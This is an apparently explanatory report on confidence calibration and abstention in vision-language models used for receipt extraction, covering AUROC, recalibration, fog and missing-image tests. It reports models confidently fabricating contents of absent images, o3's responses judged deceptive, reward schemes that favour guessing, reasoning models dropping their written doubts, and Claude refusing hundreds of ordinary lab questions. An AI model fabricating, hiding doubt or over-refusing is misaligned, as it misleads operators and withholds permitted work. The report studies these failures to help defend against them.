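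The token probabilities held more information than their mean showed. Kumar, who works for the financial software company Perfios, trained a classifier on 14 statistics of them, such as the lowest probability and the spread over alternatives, and reached an AUROC of 0.88. The statistics came from two differently worded calls, so the second reading may account for part of the gain. A classifier that used only signals from a character-recognition program did slightly better, at 0.90. Kumar concludes that the page causes most errors and that token probabilities measure this only indirectly. A combined score with 40 inputs, trained on invoices, reached 0.93 on invoices and 0.86 on receipts it had not been trained on. About 70 of the test fields were wrong, so small differences between these figures mean little.

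*Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (2026) compared P(True) with trained probes. When results from five models were pooled, P(True) was the best at ranking right answers above wrong ones. But its confident-error rate was 35% to 47%, compared with 2% to 12% for one of the probes. So the score with the best overall ranking can still be high for many wrong answers, which a gate would then let through.

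Pooling answers from several models can also inflate a confidence score's AUROC. Suppose one model is right on 90% of receipts and always reports 90%, while another is right on 50% and always reports 50%. Within each model, the score has an AUROC of 0.5. If equal numbers of answers from both models are pooled, the AUROC rises to 0.74 because the score separates the good model from the bad one. A pipeline usually runs one model, so the operator needs the figure for that model. In the financial study, P(True)'s pooled figures looked stable between English and Chinese, but its AUROC fell on Chinese material in four of the five models.

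Confidence can also be higher on risky cases in one model and lower in another. *CARLAR Influence* (2026) examined 243 cheque images and identified cases at risk of hallucinated amounts. For the amount written in figures, GPT-4.1's average confidence was 94.9 out of 100 on its risky cases and 83.7 overall, while Claude's was 65.2 on its risky cases and 75.9 overall. A confidence threshold would therefore tend to hold back Claude's risky cheques but pass GPT-4.1's. The risky cases were not necessarily the same cheques for both models, and not all of them were errors.

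### Opposite results from two small models

Ferdous (July 2026) tested whether token confidence can tell right answers from wrong ones where stated confidence fails. Ferdous gave two open models of about two billion parameters 100 photos of food, with four possible names for each dish. Ferdous then repeated the test on the same photos altered by compression, motion blur, low light, glare, rotation or lost resolution, each at three levels of severity.

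The average stated confidence of Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-2B stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions, and its AUROC was mostly near 0.5, the level of chance. Ferdous's summary gives an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99 for token confidence on the same answers, although the full results include 0.82 and 0.85 under glare.

Some of these figures are based on very few errors. Qwen named 99 of the 100 clean photos correctly, so its token AUROC of 0.92 there describes the rank of one wrong answer. Seven other conditions, excluding the darkest, produced 5 to 13 errors each. Across those seven, AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.97 for token confidence and from 0.50 to 0.88 for stated confidence, and token confidence scored higher every time. Its advantage in this model therefore looks real, though the exact numbers are uncertain.

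The prompt may partly explain why Qwen's stated confidence was nearly constant, as Ferdous acknowledges. It contained a sample reply with "Confidence: 85", close to the values Qwen gave, and the full test used only one template.

Both signals failed in severe low light, a test that reduced photos to 15% of their brightness and added random noise. Qwen's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, about chance level, but its average stated confidence fell by only 0.03 and its token confidence by 0.06. The AUROC was 0.68 for stated confidence and 0.62 for token confidence, so a threshold chosen on ordinary photos would have let many wrong answers through. SmolVLM's accuracy fell to 42% and its token AUROC to 0.54. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before calling the model, which for darkness only requires measuring brightness.

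Erol's study of March 2026 found that token confidence was almost constant in a larger Qwen model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compressed to run on small devices. The model answered 2,000 open questions about ordinary photos and got 55.6% right. Its token confidence averaged 0.999, and every answer, right or wrong, scored above 0.9. Erol also ran a blur test on the models, but these figures come from the clean images, so image damage can't explain them.

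Erol concludes that such a score has no value for a gate, and the evidence for this is strong but incomplete. All the answers fell into the top one of Erol's ten confidence bins, which doesn't distinguish a score of 0.9990 from one of 0.9999. If right answers tended to score higher than wrong ones within that bin, a very fine threshold could still help separate them. An AUROC would measure this ordering, unlike the calibration error that Erol reports. The marking was also approximate. An answer counted as right only if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it, so a correct synonym could be marked wrong.

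Erol suggests that short answers may partly explain the near-constant score, but does not settle the cause. When the answer is a single token, a model trained to follow instructions can give that token a probability near 1 whether or not it is right. Many receipt fields are equally short.

Length can also make scores misleadingly low. Erol had both models write captions for another 2,000 photos and counted a caption as right if it shared one meaningful word with the reference. By this lenient test, 92% of the second model's captions were right. But most captions from this model, SmolVLM2-500M, had a token confidence between 0.37 and 0.63, probably because a long text contains more improbable tokens. Qwen's confidence was again near 1, and 91% of its captions were right. A threshold of 0.7 would have accepted all of Qwen's captions and hardly any from SmolVLM2, although their accuracy was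 almost equal.

Ferdous and Erol used different models, tasks and measures, so their results don't contradict each other. Together they rule out a general recommendation to prefer token confidence. It can be the best signal a model provides without extra work, or it can be the same for every answer, and operators can only find out which by testing it on a labelled sample of their own images.

### What recalibration can and cannot repair

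Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, measured how far models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on questions about medical scans. All eight open models they tested, from three families and with 2 to 38 billion parameters, were overconfident. Confidence, measured by agreement across 20 runs, exceeded accuracy by 19 percentage points in the best case and 34 in the worst. Qwen3-VL-32B averaged 95% confidence but answered 65% of the questions correctly. Asking models to reason step by step helped little or not at all, and most other prompt variants did not improve calibration.

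Recalibration worked much better. Its simplest form, Platt scaling, fits a curve on a labelled sample and passes each new score through it:

new confidence = σ(a × log(c / (1 − c)) + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here *c* is the old confidence, and *a* and *b* are the two fitted numbers. For the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this cut the average expected calibration error of stated confidence from 0.243 to 0.038 on questions with fixed options, and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open ones.

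Platt scaling did not change the ranking, because its curve always rises when *a* is positive. Stated confidence from Qwen3-VL-8B had an AUROC of 0.600 on questions with fixed options both before and after scaling. ConfBench shows the same pattern on documents, where a correction for each model changed the confidence values but not the measures based on ranking.

Recalibration alone therefore cannot reduce the receipt pipeline's silent errors at a given coverage. If the gate still accepts 90,000 of 100,000 receipts, it accepts the same 90,000 as before, including the same 1,200 errors. But if receipts with a score of 99% are right only 96% of the time, recalibration changes their score to 96%, and a 98% threshold then sends them to clerks. The operator can apply the cost rule directly to the recalibrated scores.

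The new scores stay accurate only while the images resemble the labelled sample. Ferdous fitted a correction on clean photos and applied it to damaged ones. On clean photos, Qwen was right 99% of the time, but its confidence was typically 0.90. The correction doubled the log-odds, which turns 0.90 into 0.99, and the calibration error fell from 0.090 to 0.002. In severe low light, accuracy was 22%, but the same correction raised a confidence of 0.87 to 0.98, and the calibration error grew from 0.650 to 0.756.

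Improving the ranking requires new information about each image. Byun and colleagues test whether an answer depends on the image by altering the image and comparing the model's outputs before and after. If the answer stays the same when the relevant detail is gone, it may come from learned patterns rather than the image, so the method lowers the confidence score. Across the eight models, AUROC rose by 5.3 points on average, and by 10.1 points for stated confidence on open questions. With InternVL3-8B, AUROC on open questions rose from 0.614 to 0.742. This gain is useful, but more than a quarter of right-wrong pairs were still ranked in the wrong order, and the altered images require extra model calls.

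Dang and colleagues combine stated confidence, token confidence and the agreement between the two. They report that the signals often diverge and that a fitted combination predicts errors more reliably than a single signal. Combining them can change how answers are ranked, because an answer with high stated confidence and a low token probability drops below one where both are high. The method needs no access to the model beyond single-token probabilities, but token confidence would add little for a model like Erol's compressed Qwen.

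### Why models guess

A model that leaves unreadable fields blank would make the gate's task easier. Most tests discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, more than a blank. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that both the training and testing of language models reward guessing in this way.

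A common form of reinforcement learning rewards models in the same way. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) describes a reward of 1 if the model's final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Under this reward, an invented invoice number scores no worse than a blank, and occasionally it is right.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a right answer earns 1 point, a blank 0 and a wrong answer −*k*, then answering pays only when

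*q* − *k*(1 − *q*) > 0, or equivalently *q* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

where *q* is the chance of being right. For the receipt total, where the company wants automatic payment only above 98%, the matching penalty is 49 points. An ordinary accuracy test sets *k* to zero, so the top model on such a test may be one that never leaves a blank.

This argument explains why models fill in values they cannot read. It doesn't fully explain overconfidence, because a model could guess and report 20% confidence. But a reward that ignores the reported confidence does nothing to make it accurate.

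### Training a model to report better confidence

One remedy is to include the confidence in the reward. Xiao and colleagues start from a formula that earlier researchers used for text models:

reward = correct − (*c* − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 receives a penalty of 0.81, while one with a confidence of 0.2 receives 0.04. If the chance of being right is *q*, the average penalty is (*c* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *c* equals *q*, so the best policy is to report the true chance. Guessing is still worthwhile, but the guess now comes with a low confidence score that a gate can use.

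VL-Calibration, a method from Xiao and colleagues, has the model rate its confidence twice. The model describes what it sees and rates that description, then reasons towards an answer and rates the reasoning. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is closer to the lower one. If a model rates its reading of a receipt 0.3 and its arithmetic 0.9, the score is 0.45, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.60.

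The descriptions had no labels for correctness, so the method estimates it from two measurements. It hides 80% of the image and measures how much the probabilities of the model's words change. A large change suggests that the description depends on the picture. The method also measures how evenly the model spreads probability over alternative words. Training rewards a visual rating that matches the combined estimate.

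Xiao and colleagues trained on 12,000 questions and tested on 13 benchmarks, mostly of mathematical and visual reasoning. For Qwen3-VL-4B, expected calibration error fell from 0.421 to 0.098, AUROC rose from 0.524 to 0.763, and accuracy rose from 51.6% to 72.7%. Part of the AUROC gain came from training of any sort, since the strongest competing method reached an average of 0.694. *Linking Perception Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (2026) uses a related approach, training with a confidence score computed from the probabilities of all the tokens in a response.

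In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (September 2026), Yang, Han and colleagues questioned what such a score measures. They had models write a visual description, some reasoning and an answer, then replaced one of these parts with a different version and asked for the confidence again. Before Qwen3-VL-4B was trained with VL-Calibration, replacing the answer left the distribution of confidence nearly unchanged in 58% to 72% of cases. After the training, the share was 78% to 89%. Replacing the visual description left the distribution nearly unchanged in about 40% of cases before the training and 82% to 90% after.

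In a second experiment, they hid increasing amounts of the written reasoning from the model before it gave its confidence. Confidence fell slightly as they hid up to three quarters of the reasoning, then rose when they hid all of it. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" appeared in 57% of the trained model's responses, but confidence did not systematically drop after them.

The trained 4B model's score still ranked answers far better than the original model's. Yang and colleagues report average AUROCs of 0.764 and 0.537 respectively across ten benchmarks. The score may mainly reflect how hard a question looks, which would explain both results. Such a score helps a gate, because hard receipts produce more errors. But it would give the readings $48.20 and $43.20 the same confidence on the same receipt. It would also miss a rare error on an easy photo, and it could fail on a new type of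 receipt that looks easy but isn't.

The experiments do not prove that the confidence score is independent of the image. The model still had the picture and the question when it gave its rating, so it could have based the rating on the image rather than on its own written description. The tests also covered mainly mathematical questions and models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. A pipeline operator can check for this problem by taking receipts that the model read correctly, inserting a wrong total, and seeing whether the confidence score falls.

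### From small open models to frontier models

Most of the detailed evidence above comes from small open models, because researchers can read their probabilities and activations, so the exact figures should not be applied to frontier models. The best large models' stated confidence is much better than the near-constant 0.9 that Ferdous found.

The clearest evidence comes from text. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 private multiple-choice questions. They scored the models' stated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Claude's confidence ranged over the whole scale, and its answers were more accurate when its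 confidence was higher.

However, scores varied widely among these models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper model from the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.367. Five of the fifteen did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence each time. That comparison is a little harsh, since a perfectly calibrated model that is right on 70% of questions and always reports 70% scores 0.21, but Flash-Lite did far worse than that too. Its result matters for bulk pipelines because an operator with 100,000 receipts a day has a strong reason to choose a cheap model.

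A model's size and capability are separate factors, because larger models are not always more capable. In Byun and colleagues' medical tests, InternVL3-38B answered 55% of the questions correctly, while the 8B version answered 62%. Larger open models in those tests were also no better calibrated overall, with calibration improving in 8 of 15 comparisons between neighbouring sizes and worsening in 7. Within the Claude family on ConfBench, and within the model families that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested, the more capable models gave better confidence scores. Azad, Hossain and colleagues tested 18 open and closed vision-language models in *The Art of Saying "Maybe"* and found that larger ones estimated their uncertainty better.

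Three conclusions do carry over to other models. Recalibration is mathematically guaranteed to preserve the ranking in any model. Two models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how usable their confidence is, as *Cheap When Confident* found with Claude Haiku and Pixtral. And a model that is well calibrated on ordinary images may not be on damaged ones, although how far confidence lags behind accuracy will differ between models. Ferdous's main result, that token confidence outperforms stated confidence, is less certain to transfer. Ferdous leaves open whether it holds in larger models, and outsiders cannot test it in some closed models.

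An operator can measure how well each available signal separates right answers from wrong ones in a given pipeline by labelling a random sample and computing the signal's AUROC. The number of errors in the sample limits the precision of the estimate. At an error rate of 3%, collecting 100 errors takes about 3,300 labelled receipts, and an AUROC near 0.7 is then accurate to within roughly six points. A test on 100 receipts would contain only about three errors, so almost any signal could look good by chance.

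## Do models notice when an image is unreadable, missing or lacks the answer?

A receipt photo may be too dark, blurred or foggy to read, or it may never reach the model. A sharp photo may also lack the requested value, as when an employee photographs only the top half of a long receipt and leaves out the total. In all of these cases the model should abstain, by leaving the field blank or choosing an option such as "cannot tell". A random sample of receipts contains few unreadable photos and perhaps no missing ones, so a good AUROC on that sample doesn't show how the model behaves in those cases.

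### Unreadable: photos in fog

Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added artificial fog to 1,000 everyday photos and measured at what point five small open models started to fail. Most robustness tests grade damage from 1 to 5, which doesn't correspond to anything an operator can measure on site. Fauzan and Surya graded fog by visibility in metres. For each point in a photo they computed

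colour in fog = *t* × true colour + (1 − *t*) × fog colour, where *t* = e^(−3.912 *z* / *V*)

Here *z* is the distance to the object, *V* is the visibility, and *t* is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. The constant 3.912 makes *t* equal to 2% when *z* equals *V*. For an object five metres away, *t* is 73% at a visibility of 62.5 metres, 29% at 15.6 metres, 8% at 7.8 metres and practically zero at 1.95 metres.

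In each photo, a red box drawn on top of the fog marked one object, and the model had to choose the object's name from four options, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table shows the results for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-2B. The last two columns come from separate runs that added a fifth option, worded either "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" or "I don't know".

| Visibility | Accuracy | Token confidence | Stated confidence | Chose "too unclear" | Chose "I don't know" |
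|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 99% | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1% | 0% |
| 62.5 m | 97% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 8% | 1% |
| 15.6 m | 74% | 0.91 | 0.93 | 44% | 19% |
| 7.8 m | 38% | 0.82 | 0.90 | 85% | 53% |
| 1.95 m | 25% | 0.81 | 0.90 | 93% | 64% |

At 1.95 metres all five models performed at about chance, but four of them still had average token confidence between 0.68 and 0.84, and stated confidence between 0.61 and 1.00. Ferdous's low-light test found the same pattern. The fifth model, SmolVLM2, lowered its token confidence as the fog thickened, but it was underconfident even on clear photos, where its token confidence averaged 0.70 and its accuracy was 85%.

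The averages don't show how many wrong answers a confidence gate would accept. Qwen3-VL-2B gave 8,000 answers across the four worst visibility levels in fog and in a similar underwater test. Of these, 4,112 had a token confidence of at least 0.9, but only 45% of those were right. Token confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well in light fog, with an AUROC of 0.98 at 62.5 metres. The AUROC fell to 0.89 at 15.6 metres and to 0.53, barely better than chance, at 1.95 metres, where errors were most common.

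The "too unclear" option did much better. At 7.8 metres, the four confident models chose it for 85% to 97% of the photos, compared with only 1% to 4% of clear photos. But when Fauzan and Surya instead told Qwen3-VL-2B to give a low confidence number if the image was too unclear, its average stated confidence at 1.95 metres was 0.96, higher than with the ordinary prompt. The same model chose "too unclear" for 93% of the photos when that option was on the list.

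The wording of the option mattered most for this model. With "I don't know", it abstained on 53% of the photos at 7.8 metres, compared with 85% with the other wording. In the underwater test, it abstained on 30% instead of 70%. Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, chose both versions about equally often. An option that works with one model can be useless with another. SmolVLM2 chose "too unclear" for 96% of the clear photos, which would send nearly every image to a clerk.

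Even the models that made sensible use of the "too unclear" option lost some correct answers by choosing it. At 15.6 metres, Qwen3-VL-2B got 26% of the photos wrong when it had to answer, but chose "too unclear" for 44% when it could. So it rejected at least 18% of the photos as too unclear despite having named them correctly, though some of those correct answers were lucky guesses.

The models did worse when Fauzan and Surya asked yes/no questions, such as whether the object in the box was a bus, again with a "too unclear" option. At 7.8 metres the four confident models abstained on at most 10% of these questions, and at 1.95 metres on at most 1%. They answered "no" to almost everything, with an average token confidence of 0.92 to 1.00. Answering "no" is defensible when nothing is visible, but if a pipeline asks whether camera footage shows a fire, a confident "no" from a fogged lens means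 nobody gets an alarm. Asking the model what the camera shows, with "view obscured" among the answers, is closer to the question format that worked.

The fog in ImageNet-C, a widely used set of artificial image faults, is too light to show where these models fail. Fauzan and Surya matched its five severity levels to visibilities of 110 down to 55 metres, and all five models stayed within about five percentage points of their normal accuracy at every level. An operator relying on that test would conclude that the models cope with fog, although their accuracy falls halfway to chance at visibilities of 12 to 16 metres.

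The exact distances are uncertain because they depend on a program that estimates depth from a single photo. All five models have between two and five billion parameters, and two were tested on only part of the photo set. Nobody measured how well people do on the same images. Larger models may abstain more reliably. The largest of the five was the only one whose stated confidence fell clearly in the fog, from 0.95 to 0.61.

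### Missing: how a lost file becomes a receipt

Fauzan and Surya also replaced the photos with a plain grey image, and Qwen3-VL-2B's token confidence on the four-way question still averaged 0.82. A pipeline can also send no image at all.

Suppose an employee's phone loses its connection during an upload, so the expense system creates a record without a photo. The worker process fetches the record, finds no image and sends the rest of the request anyway, including an instruction such as "read the attached receipt" and a list of required fields. The provider's software handles this as an ordinary text request and returns no error. The model then generates the most likely continuation, which is a filled-in receipt. The values are plausible and correctly formatted, and they probably add up, because the model made them all up together. If a second call checks the expense using only the extracted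 values, as in OpenAI's tutorial, it can't detect that the photo was missing.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models describe an image they were never sent. The Stanford team wrote 200 questions that refer to an image, in 20 categories from chest X-rays to number plates, and sent them without images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. For example, Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate, "BYR 3342". When asked to transcribe a note, it produced a reminder to check the milk's expiry date.

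Instructions typical of a pipeline made this worse. When Asadi and colleagues told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, most confidently described the missing image 90% to 100% of the time. Adding "Number of attachments: 1" also raised the rate sharply. Pipeline prompt templates often contain a similar phrase, which stays in the request even when the image is missing. The same companies' chat apps detected the missing image more often than the models did through an API, but not once the prompt mentioned an attachment. Testing a missing image in a chat app is therefore a poor way to predict how a pipeline will handle one.

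Accuracy can also stay high when images are missing. Asadi and colleagues ran four leading models on six image and video benchmarks without the images, and the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. They relied on clues in the question, general knowledge and possibly test questions that had leaked into their training data. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. A model can also guess some fields in the receipt pipeline. If 95% of receipts are in US dollars, a model that answers "USD" without a photo is right 95% of the time, so a check of the currency field would hardly show that photos were missing. The total is a better field to check, since a blind guess is almost never right.

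### OpenAI's test and the effect of training

Models can learn to report that an image is missing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training the reasoning version of GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarding it for admitting this. Some tasks included questions about a missing image. OpenAI then tested the model on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts, with all the charts removed. It classified 9% of GPT-5's responses as deceptive, compared with 87% for o3, the company's previous reasoning model.

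The test resembles the training, so GPT-5 may do less well on missing images in other settings. Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 was at first more willing than earlier models to invent answers about missing images. OpenAI traced part of this to strict format rules such as "Only output an integer", which don't let the model mention a problem, so GPT-5.2 made up a number. Usman's text experiments with required fields showed the same conflict between following the format and reporting a problem, and a receipt pipeline creates it on every call.

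### Missing images in 28 recent models

The broadest results on current models come from *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The team, mostly at Alibaba, wrote 1,116 questions about laboratory images such as spectra, gels and microscope pictures, and gave them to 28 models with and without the images. Without the images, the models withheld an answer and explicitly cited the missing image in 9.2% of 31,248 responses. The table shows results for six models from the November 2026 version.

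| Model | Accuracy with images | Accuracy without images | Withheld an answer and cited the missing image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 37.0% | 12.8% | 51.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.2% | 19.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 44.2% | 24.5% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.6% | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9% | 31.4% | 0.8% |

Gemini 4 Argon was the most accurate model when given images, but one of the least likely to report that images were missing. Choosing a model by its accuracy would therefore not protect an operator against lost files. Progress also differed between companies. OpenAI's rate of reporting missing images rose from 13.1% for GPT-5.5 to 48.0% for GPT-6 Astra, while Anthropic's went from 0.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.0% for Opus 5 and 3.0% for Opus 5.5.

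The test is an imperfect measure of whether models notice a missing image. The prompt asked for an answer and didn't mention abstaining, and some questions contain enough text for an informed guess. Han and colleagues therefore warn that a response that doesn't acknowledge the missing image is not necessarily a hallucination. They also counted a guess as an attempted answer even if the model said the image was missing.

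Refusals need separate treatment, especially for Claude. Han and colleagues did not count blank outputs or general refusals as acknowledgements, but kept them in the total. In the run with images, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 500 of the 1,116 questions, many of them about viruses and other pathogens. It got 342 of the other 616 right, or 56%, so its 30.6% accuracy in the table mainly reflects refusals. If it also refused about 500 questions in the run without images, its 33 acknowledgements would still be only 5% of the remaining responses. A refusal is a visible failure, so it does much less harm in a pipeline than an invented value.

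A company might not fix this because ordinary accuracy scoring counts a withheld answer as wrong and a lucky guess as right. In the accuracy column, Gemini 4 Argon scored 31.4% without images, while GPT-6 Astra, which withheld half its answers, scored 19.9%. Among responses that did not cite the missing image, Astra got about 38% right and Argon about 32%. Kalai and colleagues described the same incentive to guess for language models in general.

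### Why the missing-image results differ

GPT-5 looks reliable in OpenAI's test, but it was among the models that described absent images in the Stanford study. Results differ partly because studies define failure differently. Suppose a model that received no photo replies, "I can't see a receipt, but a typical restaurant bill would be about $45." Asadi and colleagues would count this as noticing the problem, since their grading accepts any mention of a missing image or sign of uncertainty. Han and colleagues would count it as an attempted answer because it contains a concrete value. Their stricter definition better suits a pipeline that extracts only the number, since that pipeline would pay the $45.

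The questions also differ. Asadi and colleagues mostly asked for things nobody could know without the image, such as a number plate, while many of the laboratory questions contain text that narrows down the answer. OpenAI asked about charts. The models' settings differed too. The Stanford study included versions with reasoning off or set low, whereas OpenAI reported results for a reasoning model trained on this problem.

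None of these rates applies directly to receipts. Models may abstain more often when asked for a total, because the request contains no clue to the amount, but a strict output format tends to make abstention less likely. If 100 of the 100,000 daily uploads arrived without a photo and the laboratory rates held, GPT-6 Astra would report 48 of the missing photos, Claude Opus 5.5 would report three, and Gemini 4 Argon would report one. An operator can measure the real rate by sending the production prompt a few hundred times with no image attached.

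### Readable, but without the answer

A photo can also arrive intact but lack the requested information. Software has more trouble detecting this, because the file is valid and the picture is sharp.

*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested such cases with 1,404 pairs of cases based on simulated physics videos. In each pair, one case has a definite answer and the other differs by one change that makes the question unanswerable. In 202 pairs, a wall hides the decisive moment. In 500 pairs, the video stops too early, for instance while dice are still tumbling. The remaining 702 pairs change only the question, for example by asking about a ball of a colour that doesn't appear. Each pair therefore tests whether a model abstains on the unanswerable case and still answers the other.

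Pramono and colleagues gave 16 models the videos with an ordinary prompt, then with a prompt that told them to answer "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. A panel of three models, one of which was also among the 16 tested, judged the replies. The table shows five of the tested models, all older than the best current ones.

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable cases: ordinary prompt | With invitation | Abstained on answerable cases: ordinary prompt | With invitation |
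|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 83% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 78% | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 10% | 57% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28% | 39% | 1.1% | 8.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% | 76% | 2.8% | 25.6% |

With the ordinary prompt, every model abstained on fewer than half of the unanswerable cases. Adding one sentence that allowed abstention raised most of the rates substantially and barely changed accuracy on the answerable videos. A structured format with separate fields for reasons and the final answer did not have this effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on 28% of the unanswerable cases with that format and 30% without it. A "reason" field in a receipt pipeline therefore does not replace explicit permission to leave the total blank.

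The averages make the models look better at handling missing visual information than they are, because half of the unanswerable cases have a faulty question. In an earlier round of the same tests with the ordinary prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on 55% of the questions with a false premise about the dice and similar scenes. It abstained on only 6.5% when the video stopped too early and 11% when a wall hid the event. Similarly, a model may object when asked about a hotel minibar charge on a bus ticket, but still invent the total of a receipt that is cut off above the last line.

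Pramono and colleagues examined about 100 unjustified answers from each of six models and found that 87% to 99% described things that were not in the video. In 17% to 24% of cases, the reasoning models had written down doubts first and then left them out of the final answer. Reasoning helped Gemini 2.5 Flash abstain but made Qwen3-VL slightly worse at it with the ordinary prompt, so telling a model to think step by step is an unreliable fix.

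### The cost of needless abstention

A model that always abstains would catch every unanswerable case and be useless. Pramono and colleagues therefore score models by

PECS = accuracy × max(0, rate of justified abstention − rate of needless abstention)

Accuracy here is the share of answerable cases the model gets right. A model scores zero if it always abstains or never abstains. The best score was 0.29 with the ordinary prompt and 0.57 with the invitation.

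An operator can replace this general score with a calculation in dollars. In the receipt example, suppose that 1% of the 100,000 daily photos show no total and that the model's invented totals all pass the gate. As before, a wrong payment costs $25 and a review $0.50. At Gemini 3.1 Pro's rates, inviting the model to abstain would catch 830 of these 1,000 photos instead of 300, which saves about $13,000 a day after paying for the reviews. It would also cause about 2,670 more needless reviews a day, but these would cost only about $1,340, far less than the saving.

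At Gemma 4 E4B's rates, the invitation would catch 330 more photos and save about $8,100. But it would also add roughly 22,600 needless reviews, costing about $11,300 and more than tripling the clerks' workload of 10,000. The company would be better off with the ordinary prompt unless more than about 1.4% of its photos lacked a total. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the break-even point is about 0.1%. The rates come from physics videos, so the dollar amounts are only illustrative. Still, the same sentence in the prompt can save money with one model and lose it with another, depending on how often the answer is missing.

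An operator who tests abstention only on unreadable photos would miss this drawback. SmolVLM2 would have looked perfect in dense fog because it chose "too unclear" every time.

### What the activations contain

The large effect of one sentence suggests that models often have the information they need to abstain but don't use it in their answers. Pramono and colleagues looked for this information in the internal activations of Qwen3-VL-8B. They trained a probe to tell unanswerable cases from answerable ones in one type of scene, then tested it on another. Across twelve combinations of training and test scenes, the AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.91. The average was about the same when they limited the unanswerable cases to those the model had answered confidently, so the activations can indicate that a question is unanswerable even when the model answers it anyway.

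A probe could score well just by detecting the wall. Several tests make it unlikely that this fully explains the results, because a probe trained on hidden events also worked on faulty questions about fully visible scenes. The highest figures are slightly inflated because the researchers picked the best of the model's 37 layers for each combination after seeing the test results.

They then checked whether this internal signal affects what the model writes. They averaged the activations for unanswerable and for answerable cases and took the difference between the two averages as a direction:

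direction = (average for unanswerable − average for answerable) / length of that difference

With the prompt that invites "I don't know", adding a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model wrote its reply raised abstention on answerable videos from 11% to 60%, and subtracting it lowered abstention on unanswerable ones from 67% to 27%. With the ordinary prompt, adding the direction raised abstention in Qwen3-VL-8B only from 0% to 1%. The prompt seems to determine whether the signal affects the answer. Two other open models also responded to such a direction, but in one of them, LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, it had an effect with the ordinary prompt too.

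In these experiments the model received a video, but the evidence it needed was hidden, cut off or never existed. They do not show that the activations mark a missing file, though that seems likely to be easier to detect. An operator with an open model could train a probe on receipts that show the total and receipts with the total cropped off. This isn't possible with a closed model. Steering the model towards abstention is no remedy in either case, since it also made the model abstain on videos it could have answered.

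### What to check in code

A program can tell with certainty whether a request contains an image, so the pipeline should never leave that to the model. It should check immediately before the model call, because a file that was intact at upload can still get lost when the worker process assembles the request. The code should confirm that the request contains the expected number of images, that each one opens and that none is a single flat colour. It can also compare each image's digital fingerprint with the one stored at upload, which catches a photo attached to the wrong employee's record. If any check fails, the pipeline should stop the call and ask for the photo again.

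Most providers report how many tokens each request used, and an image adds a sizeable number. If a receipt request used about as many tokens as the prompt text alone would, it probably contained no image. This check runs after the call, so it also catches images lost between the company's server and the model. The code that attaches the photo should also add the phrase "the attached receipt", so that the prompt never mentions an image that isn't there.

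The quality filter before the model needs a limit on how much darkness, blur or fog it accepts. Fauzan and Surya suggest such a filter but did not test one. The limit should be set by gradually degrading the pipeline's own images until the model's accuracy drops, since a standard severity scale may stop well short of that point. The drop can be sudden. In the fog study, accuracy was nearly normal at 62.5 metres and at chance by 3.9 metres.

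Code can detect only some of the readable photos that lack the answer. A text-recognition program can look for a word such as "total" and flag receipts without one, but it will miss some faint print and unfamiliar languages. The pipeline has to rely on the model to catch these photos, so each field needs an option that gives the reason for a missing value, such as "not visible in the photo". Before using this option, the operator should test the exact production prompt on ordinary receipts, receipts with the value blacked out, and receipts with the bottom cropped off. The ordinary receipts matter as much as the others because they show how many good receipts the new option would send to clerks. The operator has to repeat the test with every new model version, since GPT-5.2 at first did worse on missing images than the models it replaced.

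## Does a second look or a second model catch the errors?

A pipeline can check an answer by asking the same model to review it, showing that model a crop of the image, re-running it on a blanked or altered image, or asking a different model. The extra call catches an error only if it does not repeat that error.

| Check | Extra model calls per image |
|---|---|
| Self-review | One |
| Looking again at a crop | One per crop, or none for images with a clear score |
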